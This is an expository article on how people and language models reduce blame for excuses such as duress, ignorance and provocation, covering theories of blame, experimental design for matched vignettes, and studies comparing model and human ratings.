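# How language models weigh excuses and mitigating circumstances when they assign blame

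## What excuses and mitigating circumstances are, and how people weigh them

A mitigating circumstance is any fact about a wrong act, or about the person who did it, that lowers the blame or punishment other people think fitting. Examples include threats, provocation, ignorance and poverty. Courts have formal rules for some of these, but people also weigh them informally, such as when they decide how angry to be with a friend who let them down.

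If a bank clerk named Anna copies a customer's account details and passes them to a thief, who empties the account, most people will blame her a good deal. If they also learn that, before she copied the details, the thief showed her a photograph of her son outside his school and said he would hurt the boy if she refused, most will blame her less and some will not blame her at all, even though she did the same thing and the customer lost the same money.

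Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read both stories and give a verdict on each. Researchers can then test whether models reduce blame for the threat as much as people do, and whether the reduction changes when a model reasons step by step before answering or is explicitly told to consider the circumstances. One hypothesis is that models reduce blame less than people do. Some studies support it, but at least one found models more forgiving of ignorance than people are. The difference matters in content moderation, where Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* that misplaced blame may lead a system to treat victims as violators.

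Any such comparison needs a human benchmark, and human judgment turns out to be messier than Anna's story suggests.

### Justifications, excuses and partial excuses

Philosophers and lawyers divide mitigating circumstances into justifications and excuses. A justification makes an act permissible in the circumstances, as self-defence does when a woman injures an attacker. With an excuse, the act is still wrong, but the agent is not fully to blame for it. An excuse that removes only some of the blame is called a partial excuse.

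Most excuses go back to two conditions that Aristotle set for holding someone responsible. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) summarises them as acting freely, without coercion, and understanding one's action. Duress (acting under another person's threat or coercion) undermines freedom, and ignorance undermines understanding.

Necessity is usually a justification. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin because she will otherwise freeze, and few people think she should have stayed outside. She breaks a rule because that is the only way to avoid a greater harm, and unlike in duress, no one is making her do it. A single story can contain both necessity and duress, as in one of the experiments below.

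Provocation, the standard partial excuse, means acting in anger caused by the victim's serious wrong. In common-law countries, it has traditionally reduced murder to manslaughter.

Hardship is harder to classify because the word covers two different things. Robinson, Jackowitz and Bartels (2012), in *Extralegal Punishment Factors*, treat a severely deprived upbringing as relevant to how blameworthy the offender is. They say the hardship that a prison sentence would cause the offender's children may be a good reason to punish less, but doesn't change the offender's blameworthiness. They say the same of remorse and apology, arguing that nearly everything relevant to blameworthiness already exists when the offence is complete. A judge can therefore shorten a sentence without thinking the offender less to blame, so a study of sentencing does not necessarily measure blame.

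Ignorance also doesn't always excuse, because people can be at fault for not knowing. Suppose a cook seasons a stew from a jar labelled "salt" that somebody else has filled with poison. Her ignorance excuses her, but if the jar had no label and smelled odd, and she used it anyway, her not knowing is part of what she did wrong. Lawyers treat such cases as negligence, and Yu and colleagues define foreknowledge to include both what the agent knew and what she should have foreseen.

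### Responsibility and blame

In one sense, Anna is responsible for the theft in both stories. She copied the details and knew what they were for, and the thief would have had nothing without her. But the threat changes how much criticism she deserves.

Yu and colleagues, drawing on earlier theories by the psychologists Kelly Shaver and Bernard Weiner, distinguish responsibility from blame. Responsibility is the extent to which an agent is accountable for an event. Blame is a further judgment about whether the agent deserves moral criticism, made after the observer has considered justifications and excuses. Blame requires responsibility, but a person can be responsible and blameless, like the woman who injured her attacker.

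Other researchers would rather drop the word "responsibility". Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, call it "hopelessly equivocal", and they have a case, because psychologists have used it to mean causation, obligation, intention and blame. One team told its participants that moral responsibility meant being worthy of blame, while another told participants that blame meant being morally responsible. Malle and colleagues also note that ratings of responsibility change less than ratings of blame when experimenters vary an agent's intention, foresight or justification. An excuse should therefore lower people's ratings less when they are asked "how responsible is Anna?" than when the same people are asked "how much is Anna to blame?"

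### The path model of blame

Malle and colleagues propose a path model, in which people get from a bad event to a judgment of blame through a sequence of questions.

Blaming begins when an observer notices an event that violates a norm. The observer then asks whether a person or group caused it. If a flood destroyed a bank's records, the observer may be sad or angry, but has nobody to blame. If a person did cause the event, the observer asks whether she did so intentionally, and the answer determines what the observer considers next.

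When an act is intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons. A wish to serve some greater good or a belief that one is under attack typically lowers blame, and good reasons can reduce it to almost nothing. Selfish and vengeful goals typically raise blame and can push it to its maximum.

When an event is unintentional, the agent's reasons are irrelevant because the agent was not trying to bring it about. The observer instead asks whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event, and then whether the agent could have foreseen it and was physically able to stop it. On this account, people blame an agent for an accident only if they ascribe or assume both the duty and the capacity. They consider duty before capacity because duty is easier to establish. Everyone knows that drivers ought not to hit pedestrians, but it takes work to find out whether a particular driver could have braked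 in time.

Anna copied the details on purpose, so the observer considers the threat as one of her reasons. If a colleague had instead tricked her into thinking the details were going to the bank's fraud department, she would not have meant to help a thief. The observer would then follow the other branch and ask whether she should have checked and whether she could have found out. Duress and ignorance may reduce Anna's blame by the same amount, but the observer considers different questions in each case. A judge who is lenient toward people who were coerced may not be lenient toward people who were mistaken.

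Guglielmo and Malle tested the sequence by giving people sparse descriptions of bad events and letting them ask for more information. People who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked who or what caused it. Once they knew that a person had caused it, they asked whether it was intentional, and once they knew it was, they asked why. The same order appeared when participants had two seconds to accept or refuse a piece of information. Monroe and Malle found that people were slower to revise their blame when a new fact moved the case from one branch of the sequence to the other. For example, most people who read that "Eric broke Monica's arm" assume it was an accident, so learning Eric's reason for doing it forces them to go back and follow the other branch. The researchers who ran these tests of the full sequence also developed the model.

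Shaver's 1985 theory adds an emphasis on foreknowledge. It holds that observers assign more responsibility and blame when the agent foresaw the harm or should have. Weiner's 1995 theory adds an emphasis on control, so that people do not blame someone for obesity caused by an untreatable medical condition, but may do so if a change of diet would help.

### Belief against outcome

Many experiments have studied ignorance as an excuse, most of them using vignettes, which are short written cases that participants judge. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) compared how much people's judgments depend on an agent's beliefs and desires and how much they depend on the harm and the agent's part in causing it. Cushman found that judgments of wrongness depended mainly on the beliefs and desires, while judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent had caused harm. An innocent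 mistake that causes harm therefore reduces judgments of wrongness more than it reduces blame.

Even for blame, though, the agent's mental state usually matters more than the outcome. Malle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Robbennolt that found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and the blame people assigned. In studies they cite that did find notable effects of outcome, differences in the agent's mental state explained six times as much of the variation in blame as differences in outcome.

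Individuals vary a good deal around these averages. In *Innocent intentions*, Young and Saxe (2009) studied cases such as a woman who mistakes a poisonous white powder for sugar, puts it in a friend's coffee and makes the friend sick. They observe that young children and some adults may think her very blameworthy. They also reported that people's forgiveness of accidental harm correlated with their neural activity.

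The excuse also works better for some wrongs than for others. In a later experiment by Young and Saxe (2011), as Kupfer describes it, participants judged poisoning a coworker much less wrong when it was accidental than when it was deliberate. But they judged violations of purity, such as eating one's dead dog, no less wrong when they were accidental.

People also notice when ignorance is the agent's own fault. Young, Nichols and Saxe found that participants judged agents' false beliefs less justified than beliefs that happened to be true, and blamed agents with false beliefs more even when no harm followed. Malle and colleagues think this explains much of the apparent effect of bad outcomes, because a bad outcome often reveals that the agent got something wrong, and observers then wonder whether she should have been more careful.

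### Coercion, and a hint about provocation

The experiments on coercion in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition* (Woolfolk, Doris and Darley, 2005) use vignettes in which Bill discovers that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home from a shared holiday, hijackers hand Bill a pistol and order him to shoot Frank, and he does.

The experimenters varied how much choice Bill had. In the moderate version, there are three nervous hijackers, troops have surrounded the plane, and Bill can see ways to stall or fight back. In the strong version, there are eight armed men, who will kill Bill, Frank and ten other passengers unless Bill shoots Frank. Some philosophers objected that a man threatened with machine guns still has a choice, so the experimenters added a version in which the hijackers inject Bill with an imaginary drug that makes disobedience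 impossible. The experimenters also varied what Bill wanted. In half of the vignettes, he has forgiven Frank and shoots him in horror; in the other half, he has already decided to kill Frank and feels no reluctance.

Seventy-two students took part in the first experiment and 48 in the second, all from philosophy classes at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each read one version and rated the statement "Bill is responsible for Frank's death" on a seven-point scale. For comparison, 48 Princeton students rated a version in which nobody coerces Bill, who buys a gun, follows Frank through the back streets and shoots him.

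| Coercion | Bill does not want to kill Frank | Bill wants to kill Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4.38 | 5.49 |
| Strong | 3.11 | 4.81 |
| Drug | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| None (Bill's wishes not varied) | 6.44 | 6.44 |

The strong threat lowers the reluctant Bill's responsibility rating by 3.3 points compared with the uncoerced killing, but it lowers the willing Bill's by only 1.6 points, although both face the same guns. People seem to consider whether the threat is why he killed. A composite measure of blameworthiness, which included items on guilt and wrongness, changed in the same directions.

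These figures call for caution because the uncoerced baseline comes from different students at a different university, and the second experiment had only about eight readers for each version. The strong version also gives Bill an argument from necessity as well as duress, because refusing would not have saved Frank and eleven more people would have died. Even with both excuses, the reluctant Bill scores 3.11, which is surprisingly high. Some of this may be an artefact. Woolfolk and colleagues suspect that some participants avoid the bottom of any scale, since even the drugged and unwilling Bill, who feels like a puppet, scores 2.25.

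Frank's affair looks like a textbook provocation, but the design cannot measure its effect because the affair is in every version. The results do hint at it, since Bill is judged more responsible when he broods on his humiliation and resolves to kill than when he forgives. This fits the path model's claim that vengeful goals aggravate blame. Provocation is therefore an awkward excuse. The same anger can look like a loss of self-control, which mitigates blame, or like revenge, which aggravates it, and the observer has to decide which it is.

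### Personal mitigation in real sentencing

Unlike students rating a story, judges make decisions that can send people to prison. In *The role of character-based personal mitigation in sentencing judgments*, Belton and Dhami (2024) analysed survey forms from 2011 to 2014 on which Crown Court judges in England and Wales ticked the factors they had taken into account. The data covered 18,224 burglaries and a larger number of assaults.

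The researchers estimated the probability of immediate custody for a reference case, a common assault at the lowest level of seriousness with no guilty plea and no other aggravating or mitigating factor. The probability was 44% without any personal mitigation, 29% with remorse, 31% with good character, and 15% if the offender was addressing an addiction. For a comparable burglary, it was 38% without personal mitigation, 25% with remorse, 24% with good character, and 8% if the offender was addressing an addiction.

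Hardship also lowered the odds of custody. Being the sole or primary carer for someone cut them by about 72% for both offences, and a serious medical condition had an effect of similar size. Under Robinson and colleagues' distinction, a caring role is a reason to spare the family but does not make the assault less blameworthy. Judges evidently give such reasons a lot of weight.

The discount for one mitigating factor can depend on which others are present and on how serious the offence is. Remorse and good character together lowered the chance of custody in the assault case to 19%, further than either did alone. But when a burglar was addressing an addiction, remorse made no further difference, and good character was associated with a slightly higher chance of custody, 13% instead of 8%. In Maslen's earlier analysis of 5,405 assaults, which Belton and Dhami review, the effect of remorse shrank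 to zero as offences became more serious.

These data are observational. Courts returned about 60% of the forms, and the forms record only the factors judges reported using. A judge who has decided on a lenient sentence has some reason to tick the boxes that support it, so the true effect of remorse may be smaller than these probabilities suggest.

### Where people discount little

Social psychologists have long documented people failing to allow for circumstances. In the "no choice" experiments associated with Edward Jones, observers inferred a person's attitudes from behaviour that the person had visibly been forced into. Woolfolk and colleagues note that later work found this tendency less pervasive than early demonstrations suggested, but they think the weight of evidence still shows that people make too little allowance for circumstances. They also cite Weiner's view that observers sometimes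 assign responsibility before considering any mitigating facts.

Mark Alicke has the most developed account of why this might happen. In his culpable control model (*Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, 2000), observers react immediately to the people and events in a story, and a negative reaction leads them to review the evidence in a way that favours blame. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (*What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, 2018) say that this "blame validation" can overwhelm people's tendencies to mitigate blame and forgive.

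In an early experiment reported in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), 174 students read about John, who was driving home at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone when he hit another car and injured its driver. Some read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present from his parents, others that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. The stories also included a second cause of the crash: spilled oil, a branch covering the stop sign, or another driver who ran the stop sign. Students named John as the primary cause in 43 of 87 cases when he was hiding the present and in 69 of 87 when he was hiding the cocaine. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated his responsibility at 6.10 on average with the present and 6.98 with the cocaine.

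People held John more responsible in the oil-spill version if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding a present, but they reduced his responsibility at least as much when he had an excuse. When the other driver ran the stop sign, John's responsibility was 4.0 points lower than in the oil-spill version if he was hiding cocaine, and 3.3 points lower if he was hiding a present. The experiment is therefore evidence that people judge an unsympathetic person more harshly, but not that they disregard his excuses.

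Alicke and Zell came closer to isolating the effect of dislike. They described an agent as rude or kind in episodes unrelated to the harm, and participants blamed the rude agent more for accidentally punching a woman and for accidentally hitting a cyclist. Malle and colleagues argue that participants may be drawing a reasonable inference about the agent's state of mind, since a man who has been rude and pushy all day is less likely to have made an honest mistake in a confrontation. They also cite four studies by Monroe and Malle in which people lowered their blame on hearing mitigating information as readily as they raised it on hearing aggravating information. If people were biased toward blame, the reductions should have been smaller.

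An experiment by Nadler complicates both positions. Character affected blame when each participant read about only one agent, good or bad, but not when participants read about both. Nadler thinks character influences people unconsciously and that they correct for it once they notice. Malle and colleagues think the comparison makes it easier to see which facts are relevant. On either explanation, how fair people appear depends partly on whether they read one version of a story or two.

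## How an experiment measures the weight of one mitigating detail

To measure how much an excuse matters to a judge, an experimenter needs a matched pair, two versions of a vignette that differ only in the mitigating detail. Two versions of Anna's story form a matched pair if their wording is identical apart from the thief's threat. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) uses vignettes of this kind about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom smokes. In one version, the smoker knew that smoking can cause kidney failure. In another, the smoker did not know, had no easy way of finding out, and lived among people who mostly did not know either. The rest of the text stays the same, so any difference in ratings comes from what the smoker knew or could have known, or from chance.

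Nadler's results suggest that people judge differently when they can compare cases, so a model should see the versions in the same arrangement as the people it is compared with. The arrangement also affects models' judgments. Hosseini and colleagues put many scenarios into one long conversation, then checked the results by asking each question in a separate conversation. In the separate conversations, models rated patients as less responsible for their own unhealthy habits, by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale.

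### The mitigation effect

The mitigation effect is the fall in mean blame when the experimenter adds the detail:

mitigation effect = mean blame without the detail − mean blame with the detail

Subtracting the model's mitigation effect from the human one tests the hypothesis that models reduce blame less than people do. Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction, here between the judge (person or model) and the condition (with or without the detail). A positive result means the model reduces blame for that detail less than people do, and a negative result means it reduces blame more.

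Suppose that people and two models rate Anna's blame from 0 to 10. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Judge | No threat | Threat | Mitigation effect | Human effect minus model effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | – |
| Harsh model | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Rigid model | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The harsh model rates Anna's blame 1.5 points higher than people do in both versions, so the threat changes its rating as much as it changes theirs. This model differs from people in baseline severity, which is how harshly a judge rates the case without the mitigating detail. The rigid model gives the plain case the same rating as people do, but the threat barely changes its rating, so only this model underweights the excuse.

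A researcher who tested only the version with the threat would find both models too severe and might conclude that both neglect duress. Averaging the two versions would be even more misleading. The harsh model would score 7.0 and the rigid model 6.75, against 5.5 for people, so the harsh model would look worse even though it handles the excuse properly.

On a proportional measure, however, the harsh model discounts slightly less than people do, because it removes 35% of its original blame and they remove 43%. The data don't show whether blame works by subtraction or by proportion, so a small interaction may depend on the choice of measure. The rigid model removes only 7% and discounts less than people do on either measure.

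### Why the difference is hard to detect

Estimating an interaction takes much more data than estimating a main effect, which is the average effect of one factor. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating simulated participants, cites a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman that puts the difference at 16 times the sample size. In a balanced experiment with two factors, a main effect compares two halves of the data, while an interaction compares four quarters and has twice the standard error. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it as reliably means cutting that standard error to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many participants. A study with 50 people per version can easily miss a real difference between people and a model, so "no significant difference" from such a study is weak evidence that the two agree.

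Models also reproduce main effects more reliably than interactions. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 published main effects from media research but only 27% of the interactions. This suggests that a model may well blame a coerced man less than an uncoerced one but miss a subtler pattern, such as students reducing Bill's blame more when he did not want to kill Frank.

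A model can reproduce an effect found in people but get its size wrong. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, ran the same statistical analysis on ratings from 522 people and three models. The people and models rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without a label giving an AI system's assessment. The label shifted the ratings of all three models, as it did people's, so all three would have passed a test of only whether the label had an effect. By a standard measure of effect size, the label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings for people and 0.2% for GPT-5.2, but 16.8% for Llama 3.2, a very small model.

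### Ratings at the ends of the scale

If the harsh model were even harsher, it might give Anna 12 without the threat and 9 with it on a scale with no upper limit. On a scale that stops at 10, it would give 10 and 9, so its three-point discount would shrink to one point and it would resemble the rigid model. Because the ceiling limits the score for the plain version first, it makes severe judges look insensitive to excuses, which biases the results towards the hypothesis that models discount too little. The floor also shrinks the measured discount of a lenient judge, who assigns little blame to begin with.

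Models' ratings cluster at the ends of scales. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Three of the questions asked whether the doctor acted from duty, and depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave all three the top mark. In two of the four conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's duty score did not vary. Cases that people rate near the middle of the scale are safer, because they leave room for ratings to move in either direction.

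### High agreement with a missing discount

Researchers often summarise how human-like a model is by correlating its ratings with people's. In Wu and Dreher's study, the character ratings of Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.92 with people's across the four versions. Yet it rated the doctor who kept quiet at 4.09 and the one who went to the newspaper at 4.08, almost no difference on a contrast central to the story. A correlation over four averages is a weak test, but adding more cases does not solve the problem. If the cases range from queue-jumping to murder, the differences between offences largely determine the correlation, and a model that ignores every excuse can still score very high.

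An average gap can mislead in the same way. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) told GPT-4o to take sympathy for a defendant into account. The average gap between its rate of upholding convictions and that of human judges fell from 21 percentage points to 18 because the model had stopped following precedent. It still treated sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants alike.

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated the weight of single factors as well as overall agreement between models and people. They collected 62 moral dilemmas from psychology papers, had experts mark which factors each contained, and obtained 25 yes-or-no answers per story from lay people. For each factor, they took the average answer to stories that had it and subtracted the average answer to stories that did not. Larger models agreed with people more often overall, but none of the models tested, all from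 2023 or earlier, showed a clear preference for harm caused as a side effect over harm used as a means, a distinction that people generally draw. The method is weaker than comparing matched pairs, because stories with and without a factor differ in other ways too.

### Vignettes that the model has already seen

Many classic vignettes are on the internet, often with their results. A model trained on them may reproduce how much an excuse reduced people's blame in the published study without being able to apply the same excuse to a new case. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested language-model agents on classic psychology experiments and found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment.

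Rewording a familiar vignette creates the opposite risk, that the model gives the old answer to the new story. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 published scenarios on which GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99, and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning greatly. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points on a scale from −4 to +4, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. One original described a man who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him"; the new version had "to shave him". People's ratings rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from −3.90 to −3.82. This is close to a test of mitigation, because changing one letter removes the bad intention. But the four models tested were old or small even in 2025, and the result may not apply to those of late 2026.

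New vignettes avoid both risks, but experimenters must still decide how much irrelevant detail to include. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked lay raters to compare moral analyses written by people and by six models. On published vignettes, raters thought four of the models were better than lay people at picking out the morally relevant features, and none were worse. On new vignettes that buried those features among irrelevant details, three models did worse than lay people. The new vignettes were both unfamiliar and messier, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the reversal came from contamination. The result is still a reason to be cautious about matched pairs. The excuse is often the only detail that stands out in them, and a model that gives it proper weight in a six-line story may overlook it in a long case file.

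### Details that change more than the excuse

A mitigating detail can carry other information. The thief's photograph of Anna's son shows that she was coerced, but also that the thief is dangerous, which may make the episode seem more harmful. Posner and Saran note that a judge might take a defendant's remorse as a sign that he never had a guilty state of mind. A lower rating would then reflect a different view of the facts.

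This matters most when people and models draw different inferences from the same words. In Wu and Dreher's study, people who learned that the doctor had reported the fraud did not change their ratings of how much he wanted to help others, but every model's ratings rose, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale. People also became more likely to think he wanted to harm his colleague, whereas the models' ratings changed only slightly or inconsistently. An experimenter can check for such differences by asking both groups how harmful, how intentional and how blameworthy the act was.

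The judge also has to believe the excuse. Suppose a judge would take three points off for a real threat but thinks it only 50% likely that Anna is telling the truth. The discount will be about 1.5 points, and the judge will seem to undervalue duress when it actually doubts Anna's story. It helps if the narrator states the threat as a fact instead of having Anna allege it. Schröder and colleagues went further and told both people and models to assume that the behaviour had happened, however unlikely it seemed.

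### Repeated runs are not a sample of people

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a researcher can put the same question to one model 100 times and get 100 answers. In a spreadsheet these look like the answers of 100 participants, but they vary only because of the random choices, not because of the differences in upbringing, experience and opinion found among people. Wu and Dreher gave each run an imaginary person's age, gender and student status, and found that this changed the ratings little.

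The answers also cluster tightly. Hosseini and colleagues tested 19 configurations of 12 models, seven of which were run both with and without reasoning mode, ten times per condition. Depending on the question, the typical configuration gave its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time.

A significance test compares a difference with the spread of the data and the number of observations. Repeated runs of a model give ratings with very little spread, and researchers can collect as many as their budget allows. If 100 people read each version of a story and their ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference of about 0.55 points between versions is just significant. With 100 runs per version of a model whose standard deviation is 0.3, the threshold is about 0.08 points. A mitigating detail can therefore have a highly significant effect on the model's blame ratings that is still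 far too small to matter.

Effect sizes that divide by the spread have the same defect. In the beard example, people's ratings moved 3.42 points and GPT-4o-mini's moved 0.08, so people's moved more than 40 times as far. Divided by the standard deviations that Schröder and colleagues report, the shifts become about 1.7 and 0.65, and the model seems to have responded fairly strongly. Mitigation effects are therefore easier to compare in raw scale points.

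A statistical test on repeated runs shows whether a particular model, given a particular prompt, responds consistently to the detail. Posner and Saran interpret the p-values from their 100 GPT-4o decisions this way. For claims about models in general, Hosseini and colleagues treat each configuration as one observation, so that ten near-identical answers don't count as ten independent ones. Adding models and stories is usually more informative than adding runs. The model version also matters. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to the validity of such research, warns that a provider may silently update a model in the middle of a study.

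### The choice of human benchmark

Lay participants are the natural benchmark for how people ordinarily blame. They can read matched pairs, and their answers show how much people disagree. But the benchmark may depend on which people are sampled. Wu and Dreher used two existing German samples of people who had read nearly the same story about the doctor, and the samples differed by 0.34 points in how far they thought he acted from duty. The samples also differed in age and recruitment, and in whether the story presented the events directly or as something the reader had heard about later. Hosseini and colleagues caution that their human data come mainly from educated Western participants. A model that differs from such a sample may be closer to people elsewhere.

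Expert labels can show whether a model applies a theory of blame correctly, for instance whether it recognises duress as an excuse. They are less useful for measuring how much a mitigating detail reduces blame, because a label such as "not blameworthy" does not specify an amount of blame, and one attribution benchmark relies on the labels of only two experts. It is also unclear whether experts judge better than lay people. Kilov and colleagues' raters did not prefer professional philosophers' analyses to lay people's, although the raters were lay people themselves and may have missed what a philosopher would value.

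Experiments with professional judges show how trained people decide under legal rules, but few judges will take part. Posner and Saran repeated one such experiment with GPT-4o. The original had 31 federal judges, and its regression directly tested the interaction between judge and sympathy. Sympathy influenced the judges but not a comparison group of law students. It did not influence GPT-4o either, so the model differed from the judges and matched the students. Since sympathy was legally irrelevant to the appeal, differing from the judges is not necessarily a mistake.

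Court verdicts come from real disputes with real consequences, and they can show whether a model would convict people whom courts acquitted. But a real case has no otherwise identical version without the excuse, so researchers cannot measure a mitigation effect from a verdict. An acquittal may mean that the court accepted an excuse, or only that the prosecution failed to prove the act. Posner and Saran add that most disputes end without a published opinion, that published opinions omit much of what the judge saw, and that a model's training data may include the outcome.

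## Ignorance and accident: vignettes given to both models and people

Ignorance is the easiest mitigating circumstance to vary in a short text, because an experimenter can change what a person knew without changing what the person did. In August 2026 Hosseini and colleagues did this with their two kidney patients. They took most of the wording from an experiment in *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?* (Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2024), so people had already answered the same questions. When a patient could not have known the risk, the models' ratings of fault fell sharply while people's hardly changed, which goes against the hypothesis that models discount blame less than people do.

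### Two patients and one kidney

Patient A and Patient B both need a kidney transplant, and whoever goes without is likely to die within a year. The only difference is that Patient B smoked, drank heavily or abused drugs, all of which can damage the kidneys, and stopped on hearing the diagnosis. A doctor thinks a relapse unlikely and gives both patients the same life expectancy, so the only reason left to favour Patient A is Patient B's past behaviour, not that the kidney would do more good in Patient A.

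The versions differ in one paragraph. In the first, both patients knew that the habit could cause kidney failure. In another, they did not know but could easily have found out, and most people in their community knew. In the last, they did not know and could not easily have found out, and most people in their community did not know either. Chan and colleagues compare these levels with the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law. The Code treats someone who takes a known risk as reckless, someone who misses a risk that a reasonable person would have seen as negligent, and someone who could not have known as neither.

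Chan and colleagues recruited 520 people online and dropped 75 who failed attention checks, which left about 150 readers for each level of knowledge. Readers chose who should get the kidney and rated their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale. Hosseini and colleagues put the same questions to their 19 model configurations, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The newest model came out in April 2026.

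The table gives the average ratings for three of the statements across the three habits. The models' middle column is calculated from their overall averages and the two outer columns.

| Statement | Judge | Knew | Could have found out | Could not have known | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B was responsible for the habit | People | 5.95 | 5.96 | 5.93 | 0.0 |
| | Models | 6.38 | 5.89 | 3.87 | 2.5 |
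| B was responsible for the kidney failure | People | 5.39 | 5.15 | 4.98 | 0.4 |
| | Models | 5.07 | 4.52 | 2.08 | 3.0 |
| It is B's own fault if A gets the kidney because of the habit | People | 5.17 | 4.77 | 4.57 | 0.6 |
| | Models | 3.82 | 3.43 | 1.45 | 2.4 |

Of these questions, the one about fault is closest to blame. Both people and models rate a patient who did not know but could have found out about 0.4 points lower on fault than a patient who knew. When the information was out of reach, people's ratings fall by another 0.2 points and the models' by another 2.0. The human mitigation effect minus the models' is therefore about −1.8 points. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the models remove 84% of the fault they assign to a patient who knew, compared with 15% for people. The true gap may be wider, because the models' rating of 1.45 when the information was out of reach is already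 near the bottom of the scale.

No single family of models drives the result. Nearly all 19 configurations responded more to the patient's knowledge than people did, on every question.

In a pattern familiar from law, the models treated careless ignorance as a slight excuse and blameless ignorance as a nearly complete one. People's fault ratings did not reliably differ between the patient who could have found out and the one who could not. This is surprising, because other experiments suggest that people notice when ignorance is the agent's own fault. Their choices about who should get the kidney did differ. Among people who read that the patients knew, 71% gave patient A the kidney, compared with 70% of those who read that the patients could have found out and 62% of those who read that they could not have known.

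The models' ratings of responsibility for the habit are harder to defend. Someone who chooses to smoke is responsible for smoking whether or not they know about the risk to their kidneys. People's ratings reflect this and stay flat, but the models' ratings fall by 2.5 points when the smoker doesn't know. Ignorance of a consequence should affect responsibility for that consequence, but in the models' ratings it also reduces responsibility for the act. The models may be treating "responsible" as another word for "to blame", an ambiguity that has also troubled psychologists.

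### How much of the gap is real

Hosseini and colleagues say that people do not factor in access to knowledge, and they describe the human differences as non-significant. But Chan and colleagues found that people who read that the patients knew the risk gave significantly higher fault ratings than people in either of the other groups. So people do assign less fault for ignorance in this story, but not much less.

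The two experiments also presented the versions differently. Each of Chan and colleagues' participants read about only one level of knowledge, while in the main run each model was given every level, for every habit, in a single conversation. Seeing all the levels together makes it obvious what the experimenter is varying, and people who could compare them might have discounted more too.

The models still lowered their responsibility ratings sharply in the check with separate conversations, which matches the human experiment more closely. Across the four ratings, the average shift between the two formats was only −0.04 points, so the format is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

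Participants' disbelief about what the patients knew could explain more of it. Chan and colleagues asked participants what share of their own community would know that these habits can harm the kidneys. Participants assigned roughly 0.01 points more fault for each percentage point in their estimate. Someone who thought 90% of the community knew would rate fault about half a point higher than someone who thought 40% did, a difference nearly as large as the whole effect of the knowledge paragraph. These participants had all correctly reported what the patients in the story knew, but they may have remembered it without quite believing it, especially since nearly everyone has heard that smoking is bad for you.

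People who only half believed the story would reduce blame less than models that fully believed it. Researchers could test this by asking the human participants how likely it is that Patient B really had no idea.

### The patient who was misinformed

Hosseini and colleagues added three versions in which an unnamed third party, another person or an AI agent had told the patients that the habit does not cause kidney failure. The models rated these patients almost exactly like patients who could not have known. The difference was detectable on only two statements, where it was no more than about 0.2 points. Average ratings for the three sources of bad advice were also close, at 0.1 to 0.3 points apart.

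This is generous, because the misinformed patients may well have been careless. Somebody told them that smoking was safe for their kidneys, but the truth could still have been easy to find, and their neighbours could all have known it. On the path model of blame, an observer would want to know whether the patients should have checked. A patient who relied on a specialist has a better excuse than one who relied on a stranger, and the vignette does not specify who told them. The models seem to have resolved this uncertainty in the patients' favour.

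Chan and colleagues had no such condition, so this experiment can't show whether people would do the same or how the mitigation effect compares between models and people. It suggests only that the models' leniency covers false belief as well as missing information.

### The patient who stopped

In another set of vignettes, the researchers varied whether Patient B gave up the habit after the diagnosis or continued it. The habits were the same three plus unhealthy eating, and the ratings ran from 1 to 5. The human and model designs match more closely here, because Chan and colleagues' 188 participants read all eight versions, as the models did.

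| Patient B is responsible for | Fall in people's ratings when B stopped | Fall in models' ratings when B stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The habit | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| The kidney failure | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Not getting the kidney | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The averages are close and rise in the same order, although some models reduced responsibility for not getting the kidney considerably more than people did. The order makes sense because stopping cannot undo years of drinking, but it does affect what the patient deserves afterwards. In that way, stopping is more like an offender's remorse than an excuse.

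The near match also suggests that the result on ignorance doesn't come from models simply lowering their ratings whenever a story contains something in Patient B's favour. If it did, models should have overshot here as well, but on average they barely did.

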